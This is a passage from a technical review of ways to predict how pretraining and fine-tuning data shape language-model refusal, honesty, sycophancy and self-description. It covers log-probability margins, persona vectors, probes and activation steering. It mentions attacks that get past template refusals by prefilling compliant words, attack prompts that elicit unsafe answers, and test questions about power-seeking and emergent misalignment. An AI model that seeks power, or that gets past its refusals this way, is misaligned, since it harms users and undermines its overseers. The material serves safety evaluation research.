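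Ettinger and colleagues also measured perplexity on real and synthetic chat conversations, counting only the tokens that are difficult to learn. Leaving out the easy tokens reduces the dilution that makes average loss uninformative about refusal. But the few tokens that determine whether a model refuses aren't necessarily difficult to learn. In midtraining, the team tested candidate mixtures both on the base model and on how well the model responded to post-training. A developer interested in refusal could run the second test and measure refusals as well.

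### Measures for behaviour

The same kinds of score can be built for behaviour. The table lists four possible versions.

| Measurement | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on transcripts that show the behaviour | How well the model predicts an assistant that acts this way | The opposite behaviour may be even more probable |
| Log-odds margin between refusing and complying | Which of two replies to a request is more probable | Other ways to refuse or comply |
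| Margin between an aligned and a misaligned option | Which action the model favours in a described situation | What it does when nobody lists the options |
| Probability of self-descriptive statements | What kind of speaker the model expects the assistant to be | Traits that appear only in conduct |

For a transcript, the developer should score only the assistant's words, since the user's request would otherwise make up much of the loss. This measurement is the closest equivalent of correct probability, so it may work best in very small models. The margins resemble the scores that did better near the target size. The third measurement can use Tice and colleagues' two-choice questions, and recording a log-odds margin instead of each choice would show how close the choice was.

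To measure self-description, a developer could ask the model "Are you a person?" and compare the probabilities it gives to "I am an AI system" and "I am a human being". The probability of either answer alone is hard to interpret, because a model trained on more conversation may give a higher probability to every sentence that starts with "I am".

To measure honesty, the developer could calculate two margins between a true statement and its negation, one after a neutral question and one after a pressure prompt of the kind used in MASK. If the margin is clearly positive after the neutral question but negative after the pressure prompt, the model under pressure assigns a higher probability to a statement that contradicts its apparent belief. If the neutral margin is close to zero, the model has no clear belief to contradict.

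### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's locked door. The developer compares a six-token refusal, "I can't help with that.", with a twelve-token compliant opening, "Sure, here is a simple way to open that lock:". As before, the margin is the refusal's log probability minus that of the compliant opening.

The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the refusal's six tokens have log probabilities of −1.6, −0.9, −0.5, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1, which add up to −3.6. The compliant opening has twelve tokens, starting with "Sure" at −1.2, and their log probabilities add up to −6.4.

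| | Refusal | Compliance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Whole sentence | −3.6 | −6.4 | +2.8 |
| Average per token | −0.60 | −0.53 | −0.07 |

The whole-sentence margin favours refusal by about 16 to 1, while the other two slightly favour compliance. The compliant sentence has a low total probability partly because it is longer, and each additional token lowers that probability.

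A fixed difference in length would matter little in a mixture fit if it affected every model equally, because the intercept would absorb it. But suppose a new mixture makes the model better at conversation in general, so the log probability of every token rises by 0.05. The refusal gains 0.3 and the compliant opening gains 0.6, so the whole-sentence margin falls from 2.8 to 2.5. It then looks as if the mixture has made refusal less likely, even though every token gained equally. The margin between the per-token averages doesn't change.

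Averaging also has a drawback: it gives the predictable end of a sentence as much weight as the word that commits the model to refusing. A simpler solution is to choose nearly identical replies, such as "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that". Magnusson and colleagues got the best results on most of their benchmarks by normalising for the number of characters, though the replies they scored were answers to factual questions.

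None of these margins measures how often the model refuses, because the two sentences have probabilities of only about 2.7% and 0.2%, and the model would give some other reply about 97% of the time.

### Where the probabilities mislead

One remedy is to include more wordings. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines refusal probability as the sum of the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases. If "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" has a log probability of −4.2 in the example, adding it raises the total refusal probability from 2.7% to 4.2%. But a longer list can also include phrases that aren't always refusals. The paper's list includes "No,", which could begin a helpful answer to a yes-or-no question.

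A proxy that covers most refusals may not measure refusal well either. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log probability of "I can't" to measure refusal in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This proxy covers about 88% of the model's refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 prompts. But a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered prompt only about 76% of the time (an AUROC of 0.764). This test compares prompts within one model, and comparing models trained on different data mixtures could be easier or harder.

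A margin's value also depends on which two sentences the developer compares. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass their input through the same layers several times. They compared the probability of a fixed refusal with that of a sentence that begins to comply, such as one starting "Sure, here is how to". A compliant sentence that repeats words from the request may be easy to predict, so the margin could favour compliance even in a model that usually refuses.

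This need not ruin a mixture fit, which depends on differences between models. Azizi and colleagues report that the probability measure agreed with three measures based on generated text on how safety changed when the models ran fewer passes. They also computed the probability measure for harmless prompts, to distinguish a general shift towards refusal from one specific to harmful requests. Developers should do the same, because if forum threads often quote chatbots saying "I can't help with that", a model trained on them may assign that sentence a higher probability after any request.

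The harmful and harmless prompts should also share vocabulary. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that after training linked a keyword to a stock refusal statement, models complied less often with prompts containing it. A margin measured only on prompts full of alarming words could reflect this kind of association.

A model that nearly always starts with a refusal may not refuse robustly. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, examined a model that had learned to give template refusals when attacked. When they started its reply with the first few words of a compliant answer, the model often kept complying or produced broken text. The margin at the start of a reply can't detect this weakness, but the developer could also measure the margin after a few compliant words.

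Two-choice questions have a different problem, because the format can change the behaviour. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions that the Llama model usually refused when they were open-ended. Whether a model answered correctly also did not predict whether it would refuse the open-ended version. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) also reports more refusals when the prompt doesn't force an answer.

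Choosing between two actions isn't the same as answering a dangerous question, so a developer can't treat the margin between two options as a measure of refusal. This difference doesn't invalidate the misalignment rates from alignment pretraining. Scoring only one form of each answer letter can also give a misleading result. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) notes that a model may split its probability between "A" and "a", and that combining such equivalent tokens often changes which answer is most probable.

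A margin measured in a base model may not hold after post-training. In the 4chan experiments, adding toxic text to the pretraining data made base models more toxic, but after preference optimisation the models trained on it were less toxic than those trained without it. A prediction based on the base models would have been wrong, and measuring them more precisely would only have increased confidence in it. It is safer to apply the intended post-training to each proxy model before measuring its margins, at least for a few mixtures.

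### A test for a proxy metric

A developer can check all of these problems at once by testing whether the proxy predicts the behaviour of finished models:

1. Set some mixtures aside before choosing the proxy, its prompts or its scoring rule.
2. Train small models on them and compute the proxy.
3. Train models of the target size on the same mixtures, post-train them and measure how often they show the behaviour, averaging over several seeds.
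4. Compute the decision accuracy of the proxy, and of validation loss from the same small models.

To pass, the proxy has to rank the finished models clearly better than chance and better than validation loss does. Loss is a reasonable baseline because the developer will already have measured it. Lower loss could go with more refusals or fewer, so the developer should use the other mixtures to determine which. A direct count of refusals in the small models is another useful baseline, since a proxy that can't beat it has little purpose.

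The test needs a fair number of mixtures. Twelve mixtures give 66 pairs, but because the pairs share mixtures, a proxy with no predictive value would still score above 68% about one time in twenty. With 25 mixtures, that threshold falls to about 62%. Noise in the finished models also limits the score. If single models were as unreliable as those of Chang and colleagues, a proxy that reproduced the average order perfectly would score only about 77% against single models.

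No published study appears to have run this test for refusal, honesty or self-description. Magnusson and colleagues and Heineman and colleagues used only capability benchmarks. However, a first attempt may not require any new pretraining. The base models in Chang and colleagues' refusal study match the largest ones in *DataDecide* in size, number of corpora and number of seeds. If the corpora are the same, someone could compute margins on the smaller public models and compare the rankings with that study's refusal rates. Success would be the first direct evidence that a proxy can rank pretraining data by its effect on a disposition, but it wouldn't establish that a mixture fit works, because the corpora are not a systematic set of mixtures.

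### Rare behaviours

Probabilities are most useful for behaviours too rare to appear in an ordinary test. If every model in a swarm gives dangerous help on 0 of 200 prompts, the counts are identical and can't be used to fit a predictor, although the models may assign different probabilities to dangerous answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures for a single model. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. Most prompts have a tiny one, so much of the risk comes from the few worst. If $p_n$ is the highest elicitation probability expected among $n$ prompts, then for large $n$ it roughly follows

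$$-\log p_n = A\,n^{-\beta}$$

The team estimated $A$ and $\beta$ from the ten worst prompts in a small test. In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The negative log probability falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

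Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000 in tests of misuse, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They mostly used the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes one pass through the model to compute, but smaller tests with repeatedly sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts. The method also worked for two-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, though the team cautions that these answers might not match behaviour on open-ended prompts.

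These forecasts predict how the same model will behave on more prompts, not how models trained on other mixtures will behave. A developer could forecast the risk for each model in a swarm and then fit that risk as a function of the mixture proportions, but no one seems to have tried this. Each forecast would be based on only ten prompts, and Jones and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to which prompts are in the test. Giving every model the same prompts would remove some of that variation from the comparison.

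## Proxy metrics taken from activations and training data

Before a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, each of its layers represents the text so far as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. Researchers have started to use activations to predict how training will change a model's behaviour, in some cases before the training begins. If this worked for pretraining, a developer could score the forum threads directly and might need far fewer proxy models. But most of the tests involve fine-tuning, which changes an existing model slightly, whereas a new pretraining mixture produces a different model from the start.

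### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the best-known tool of this kind in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one:

1. Write pairs of contrasting instructions, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite.
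2. Have the model answer the same questions under both, and use a judge model to discard answers that are incoherent or don't show what the instruction asked for.
3. Average the activations at one layer over the remaining answers in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ is the average for answers with the trait and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ is the average for answers with its opposite. To check that the direction affects behaviour, researchers use activation steering to push the model towards the trait and measure whether the trait becomes more common. The 4chan experiments also used activation steering, but to push the model away from a trait.

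The same direction can be used to score a training dataset. For each prompt $x_i$, the developer compares the activations for the dataset's response $y_i$ with those for the response $\hat{y}_i$ that the model would have given anyway. The average difference along the direction is the projection difference:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathbf{h}(x_i, y_i) - \mathbf{h}(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big]\cdot\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

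In an invented example with only two activations, sycophantic answers average (4, 5) and frank answers average (1, 1). The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the scores of two datasets along this unit vector.

| Dataset | Dataset's responses | Model's own responses | Projection of the dataset | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
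| Flattering business advice | (2, 3) | (1.5, 1) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Wedding toasts | (3, 2) | (3, 1.5) | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The two datasets look almost equally sycophantic on their own. But the model already flatters people in wedding toasts, so training on more toasts should change its behaviour very little.

A positive projection difference doesn't guarantee that the trait will increase. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out that the extracted direction may contain a generic component that many datasets share. Chen, Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing several datasets along one direction. But to forecast a new dataset's effect this way, the developer must first train the same model on some known datasets.

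### Predicted and actual changes in values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* avoided those extra training runs by comparing many values within one dataset. The paper measured the values of Olmo 3 7B with 43,960 questions, each of which set two values against each other. The values came from a list of 265 that included "luxury" and "trauma responsiveness". A judge rated how strongly each answer favoured either value, and a statistical model turned the ratings into a score for every value. Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference optimisation.

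In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels then tried to predict these changes from the training data and the earlier model alone. For preference data, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's and projected the difference onto a direction for each value. The predicted and actual rankings were positively correlated for most of the models they tested, with a rank correlation of 0.741 for the preference optimisation of Olmo 3 7B.

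That is a strong correlation, but most of it may come from a single change. Sun and colleagues found that the values shifted mainly because the model became less likely to refuse. In their test, refusing is the best way to score highly on some values. For example, an answer can score highly on "intellectual property rights" by declining to reproduce a book. If training only makes a model refuse less, its scores on all such values fall together, and a method that detects only this effect will appear to predict changes in dozens of values.

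To reduce this effect, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* adds a second set of questions that seldom lead to refusals, but the changes in values are still somewhat correlated with refusal. This is less of a problem when forecasting refusal itself. A developer forecasting honesty or self-description would need to check that a proxy predicts more than a general change in caution.

In the same experiments, the method wrongly predicted that one preference dataset would make the model safer, because the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. Training made the model less safe, because even the preferred answers were less safe than the ones it already gave. Text embeddings, which represent a passage's meaning without using the trained model, predicted changes from supervised fine-tuning better than activations did. But the embeddings failed on a dataset of buggy code, where activations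 gave a moderate correlation. Any activation-based proxy should therefore have to predict better than both text embeddings and validation loss.

In a larger test, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*) trained four base models on 49 values, one value at a time, and measured how each run affected 66 values. They scored each effect as the fraction of the remaining gap to 100% that training closed, so a model that followed a value in 60% of scenarios before training and 80% after scored 0.5. They then checked whether values with similar directions also affected each other more.

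The best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. No similarity score could have reached a correlation above about 0.89, because a similarity score is the same whichever value comes first, but the effect depends on which one the model is trained on. For example, training on honesty might increase kindness more than training on kindness increases honesty. A correlation of 0.45 is useful for choosing which values to test, but too weak to replace the tests.

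The same team also trained 64 versions of one model, each on a random combination of six values. Models trained on values with more similar persona vectors stuck to those values more reliably when the researchers inserted a contrary answer into the conversation (correlation 0.43, 95% interval about 0.2 to 0.6). This is the closest existing test to a swarm, since it compares many models trained on different combinations of data. However, all 64 started from the same pretrained model, and the team didn't systematically vary the share of each value.

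### Simulating training with average activations

Projection requires the developer to choose a trait and extract a direction for it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, skip this step. They run the candidate dataset through the existing model, average the activations at the last token of each example, and add the average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

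$$\tilde{\mathbf{a}}^{(l)} = \mathbf{a}^{(l)} + \alpha\,\mathbf{h}_f^{(l)}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ is the activation vector at layer $l$ for the test question, $\mathbf{h}_f^{(l)}$ is the dataset's average activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model's answers are then used to predict its answers after training on the dataset.

Four of the test datasets looked harmless but shifted a model's preferences, for example towards naming the panda as its favourite animal. Researchers and language models had screened these datasets for obvious references to the target. Four other datasets contained ordinary instructions or code, and for these the team measured how often attack prompts produced unsafe answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B as percentages.

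| Dataset | Outcome | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Names the panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | Names the UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Reagan | Names Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York | Names New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Instructions with safety topics | Unsafe answers | 40.8 | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| Instructions without safety topics | Unsafe answers | 40.8 | 44.9 | 52.1 |
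| Secure code | Unsafe answers | 40.8 | 47.9 | 45.1 |
| Insecure code | Unsafe answers | 40.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

The forecasts had the right direction in seven of the eight cases. The exception was New York, where the preference also collapsed after fine-tuning on ordinary data, so the cause was probably fine-tuning in general rather than the dataset. The size of the change was harder to predict. The forecast rise for Reagan (12.6 points) was almost the same as for pandas (12.4), but the actual rises were 89 and 16.6 points.

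Someone choosing a mixture mostly needs to know how the options rank. The four datasets in the safety test form six pairs, and the forecasts ordered only two correctly, because they overestimated the effect of the instructions and underestimated that of the code. Four datasets are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no evidence here that the method can rank datasets by their effect on safety.

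The forecasts also depend on $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome would have difficulty choosing the best value. With 32 examples from the Reagan dataset, the forecast was 21.4% at $\alpha = 2$ and 3.2% at $\alpha = 3$, where the model began to produce nonsense. They didn't test a mixture of biased and ordinary examples, which they expect to be harder.

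Other researchers start from a change in behaviour that has already happened and look for the training examples responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* does this by representing both the change and the individual examples as activation vectors. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple approximations match or outperform influence functions, a standard method for this kind of search, and run more than 20 times faster. These methods can help a developer clean up a dataset after a bad result, but they can't forecast the result because they need the trained model first. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) describes a newer Goodfire method that predicts which behaviours preference training will strengthen or suppress.

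### Persona directions during pretraining

A developer who wants to read persona vectors in proxy models needs to know whether base models have them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so they described a fictional character called Alex and had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

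Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text that shows the trait. The evil direction reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one was still weak at the end of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints also steered the fully post-trained model, so post-training apparently keeps these directions and changes how strongly the model expresses them. Most of the suppression of traits happened during preference optimisation.

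This is encouraging for proxy models, but an early checkpoint of a large model is very different from a small model. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training 7 billion parameters on 12 billion tokens takes as much compute as training one billion parameters on 84 billion tokens. A proxy model with one billion parameters might have usable directions after that much training. The 30-million-parameter proxies in Olmix might never write well enough for anyone to extract directions from them.

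The directions also kept changing. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 unrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 0.3 is far above chance, but most of the direction was still different. The directions also depended on the extraction method. When the team elicited evil behaviour through stories or dialogues instead of descriptions of Alex, the directions had cosines below 0.5 with one another, although all of them could steer the model. A developer would have to use one method throughout a swarm and check that another gives a similar ranking.

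The results were broadly similar for Apertus, a second model with 8 billion parameters, except that evil directions extracted before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through its pretraining, had almost no effect on the post-trained version. Even where steering works, it shows only that pushing a model along a direction changes its behaviour, not that a base model that naturally lies further along the direction will become a worse assistant, which a developer comparing mixtures would need to know.

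### Representing a concept and acting on it

Another possible proxy is how well a model represents a concept such as harm. To measure this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They built six datasets on subjects such as truth, sycophancy and jailbreaks, using pairs of texts that differ only in the part that determines the label. One pair consists of a true statement that a man served in the United States Army and a false statement that he served in the Marine Corps.

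Probe error is one minus the AUROC, or the chance that the probe ranks a random true and false statement the wrong way round. With plenty of labels, it fell as a power law in model size $N$ (in billions of parameters):

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

On the truth dataset, $A$ was 0.15 and $\alpha$ was 0.22 for the Qwen2.5 models, so doubling the size cut the error by about 14%. With only $D$ labels, the error lies between this floor and the 0.5 expected from guessing:

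$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The constant $B$ was 3,400. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.44 for the smallest model and 0.18 for the largest. Both laws held for five model families and six tasks, although each needed its own constants. When fitted on smaller models, the laws predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

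Probe error is regular enough to extrapolate, which no one has shown for refusal rates. But the labels describe the text the model reads, not how the model responds. In the jailbreak dataset, both texts in a pair end with the same refusal, and only the harmfulness of the request differs. A probe can therefore classify every text correctly whether the model would refuse the harmful request or comply with it.

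A simple formula shows why the two can come apart. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the direction a probe uses for harm, and suppose the log-odds margin between refusing and complying is

$$m = a + b\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h})$$

If $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ is 2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones, a probe separates them perfectly. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1.5$, the margins are 3 and −3, so the model usually refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. With $b = 0$, it treats both kinds of request the same. Probe accuracy depends on how well the requests separate along $\mathbf{w}$, but behaviour also depends on $a$ and $b$, which post-training can change.

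Pretraining encourages a model to represent harm without avoiding it, because the model has to predict the words of both a villain and a nurse. In the 4chan experiments, a cleaner representation of toxicity may even have made it easier to suppress. *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?*, a forum post, describes a related result by Ashkinaze and colleagues, who showed nine models examples in which each moral value always came with the same writing style, then separated the two. The models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, which is worse than chance, although they chose correctly when told which option embodied which value. They could clearly recognise a value without using it to choose, but they learned from examples in the prompt, and training might give a different result.

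### Scoring a pretraining mixture

For pretraining, the most tempting use of these methods is to score the sources themselves. Suppose a developer runs samples of each source through an existing model and projects the average activations onto a trait direction, which gives a score $s_j$ for source $j$. The average for a mixture is just the weighted average of its sources:

$$s(r) = \sum_j r_j s_j$$

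In an invented example, forum text scores 1.0, web pages 0.4, books 0.1, reference works −0.1 and code −0.2. Raising forum text from 5% to 15% of the mixture increases the mixture's score by 0.12 if only code shrinks, and by 0.08 if everything else shrinks in proportion. The developer could score any number of mixtures this way without training a model. Converting the scores into refusal rates would still require some trained models, but the log-odds regression would need only an intercept and one slope instead of five coefficients.

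However, a weighted average is linear in the shares. If the forecast only rises or only falls with the mixture's score, no set of source scores can reproduce the 4chan experiments, where toxicity after preference optimisation fell and then rose as the share of 4chan data grew. Averages also ignore interactions between training stages, such as the reversal that Tice and colleagues saw after post-training.

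The projection difference is even harder to apply. Pretraining documents have no separate prompt and response, and a randomly initialised model has no natural responses to compare them with. The developer could split forum threads in two and compare the real second halves with an existing base model's continuations. But a base model that has already seen many forum threads will continue them in much the same style, so the difference could be close to zero even if more forum text would change the finished assistant's behaviour. These methods seem better suited to midtraining, where the developer trains an existing model on selected data, as in fine-tuning.

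The alternative is to train the swarm and measure directions in each proxy model. The developer can't reuse one model's vector, because separately trained models assign their activations differently and a vector from one has no particular meaning in another. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found that the pattern of which values had similar directions was highly consistent across their base models and training methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. This is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns how traits relate to one another and doesn't show how strongly any given model has a particular trait.

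To compare that strength across a swarm, the developer would need a common scale. One option is to measure where a model's ordinary answers lie between the two extremes used to extract the direction:

$$q = \frac{(\bar{\mathbf{h}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-})\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^{2}}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation for answers to neutral prompts, and $q$ is 0 if these answers match the frank extreme and 1 if they match the sycophantic one. In the invented example, the model's own business advice averages (1.5, 1), which gives $q = 0.06$. A mixture could also change the scale itself by changing how extreme the two reference groups are, so the developer should report the length of $\mathbf{v}$ alongside $q$.

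To test $q$ over a swarm, the developer would compute it for every proxy model and check it on held-out mixtures in the same way as probabilities, with the log-odds margin as an additional baseline. The test should include several seeds for some mixtures, because nobody seems to have measured how much $q$ varies between pretraining runs on the same data. The developer should also fix the directions in advance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) instead projects activations onto 150 random directions and fits a regression to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning. A swarm of 18 proxy models would provide only 18 rows of data, far too few to choose reliably among 150 predictors.

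Measuring activations in trained models takes somewhat more compute than measuring probabilities. Computing a margin on 200 prompts requires the model to score 400 fixed replies. Extracting one direction from 100 answers in each group requires 200 generated answers and, if a judge rates both trait and coherence, 400 judgements. Both take trivial compute next to pretraining. A margin can also be computed for models too small to write coherent answers, which matters more in practice than the difference in compute.

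Scoring the data alone can save a lot of compute because it could make some of the training unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' method took between 10% and 27% of the processor time of a light form of fine-tuning, and the saving over pretraining would be far greater. In the study of Olmo's values, a 1% sample of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions as the full dataset. Since scoring takes so little compute, a developer already training a swarm could score every source beforehand and later check whether the scores predicted the fitted coefficients.
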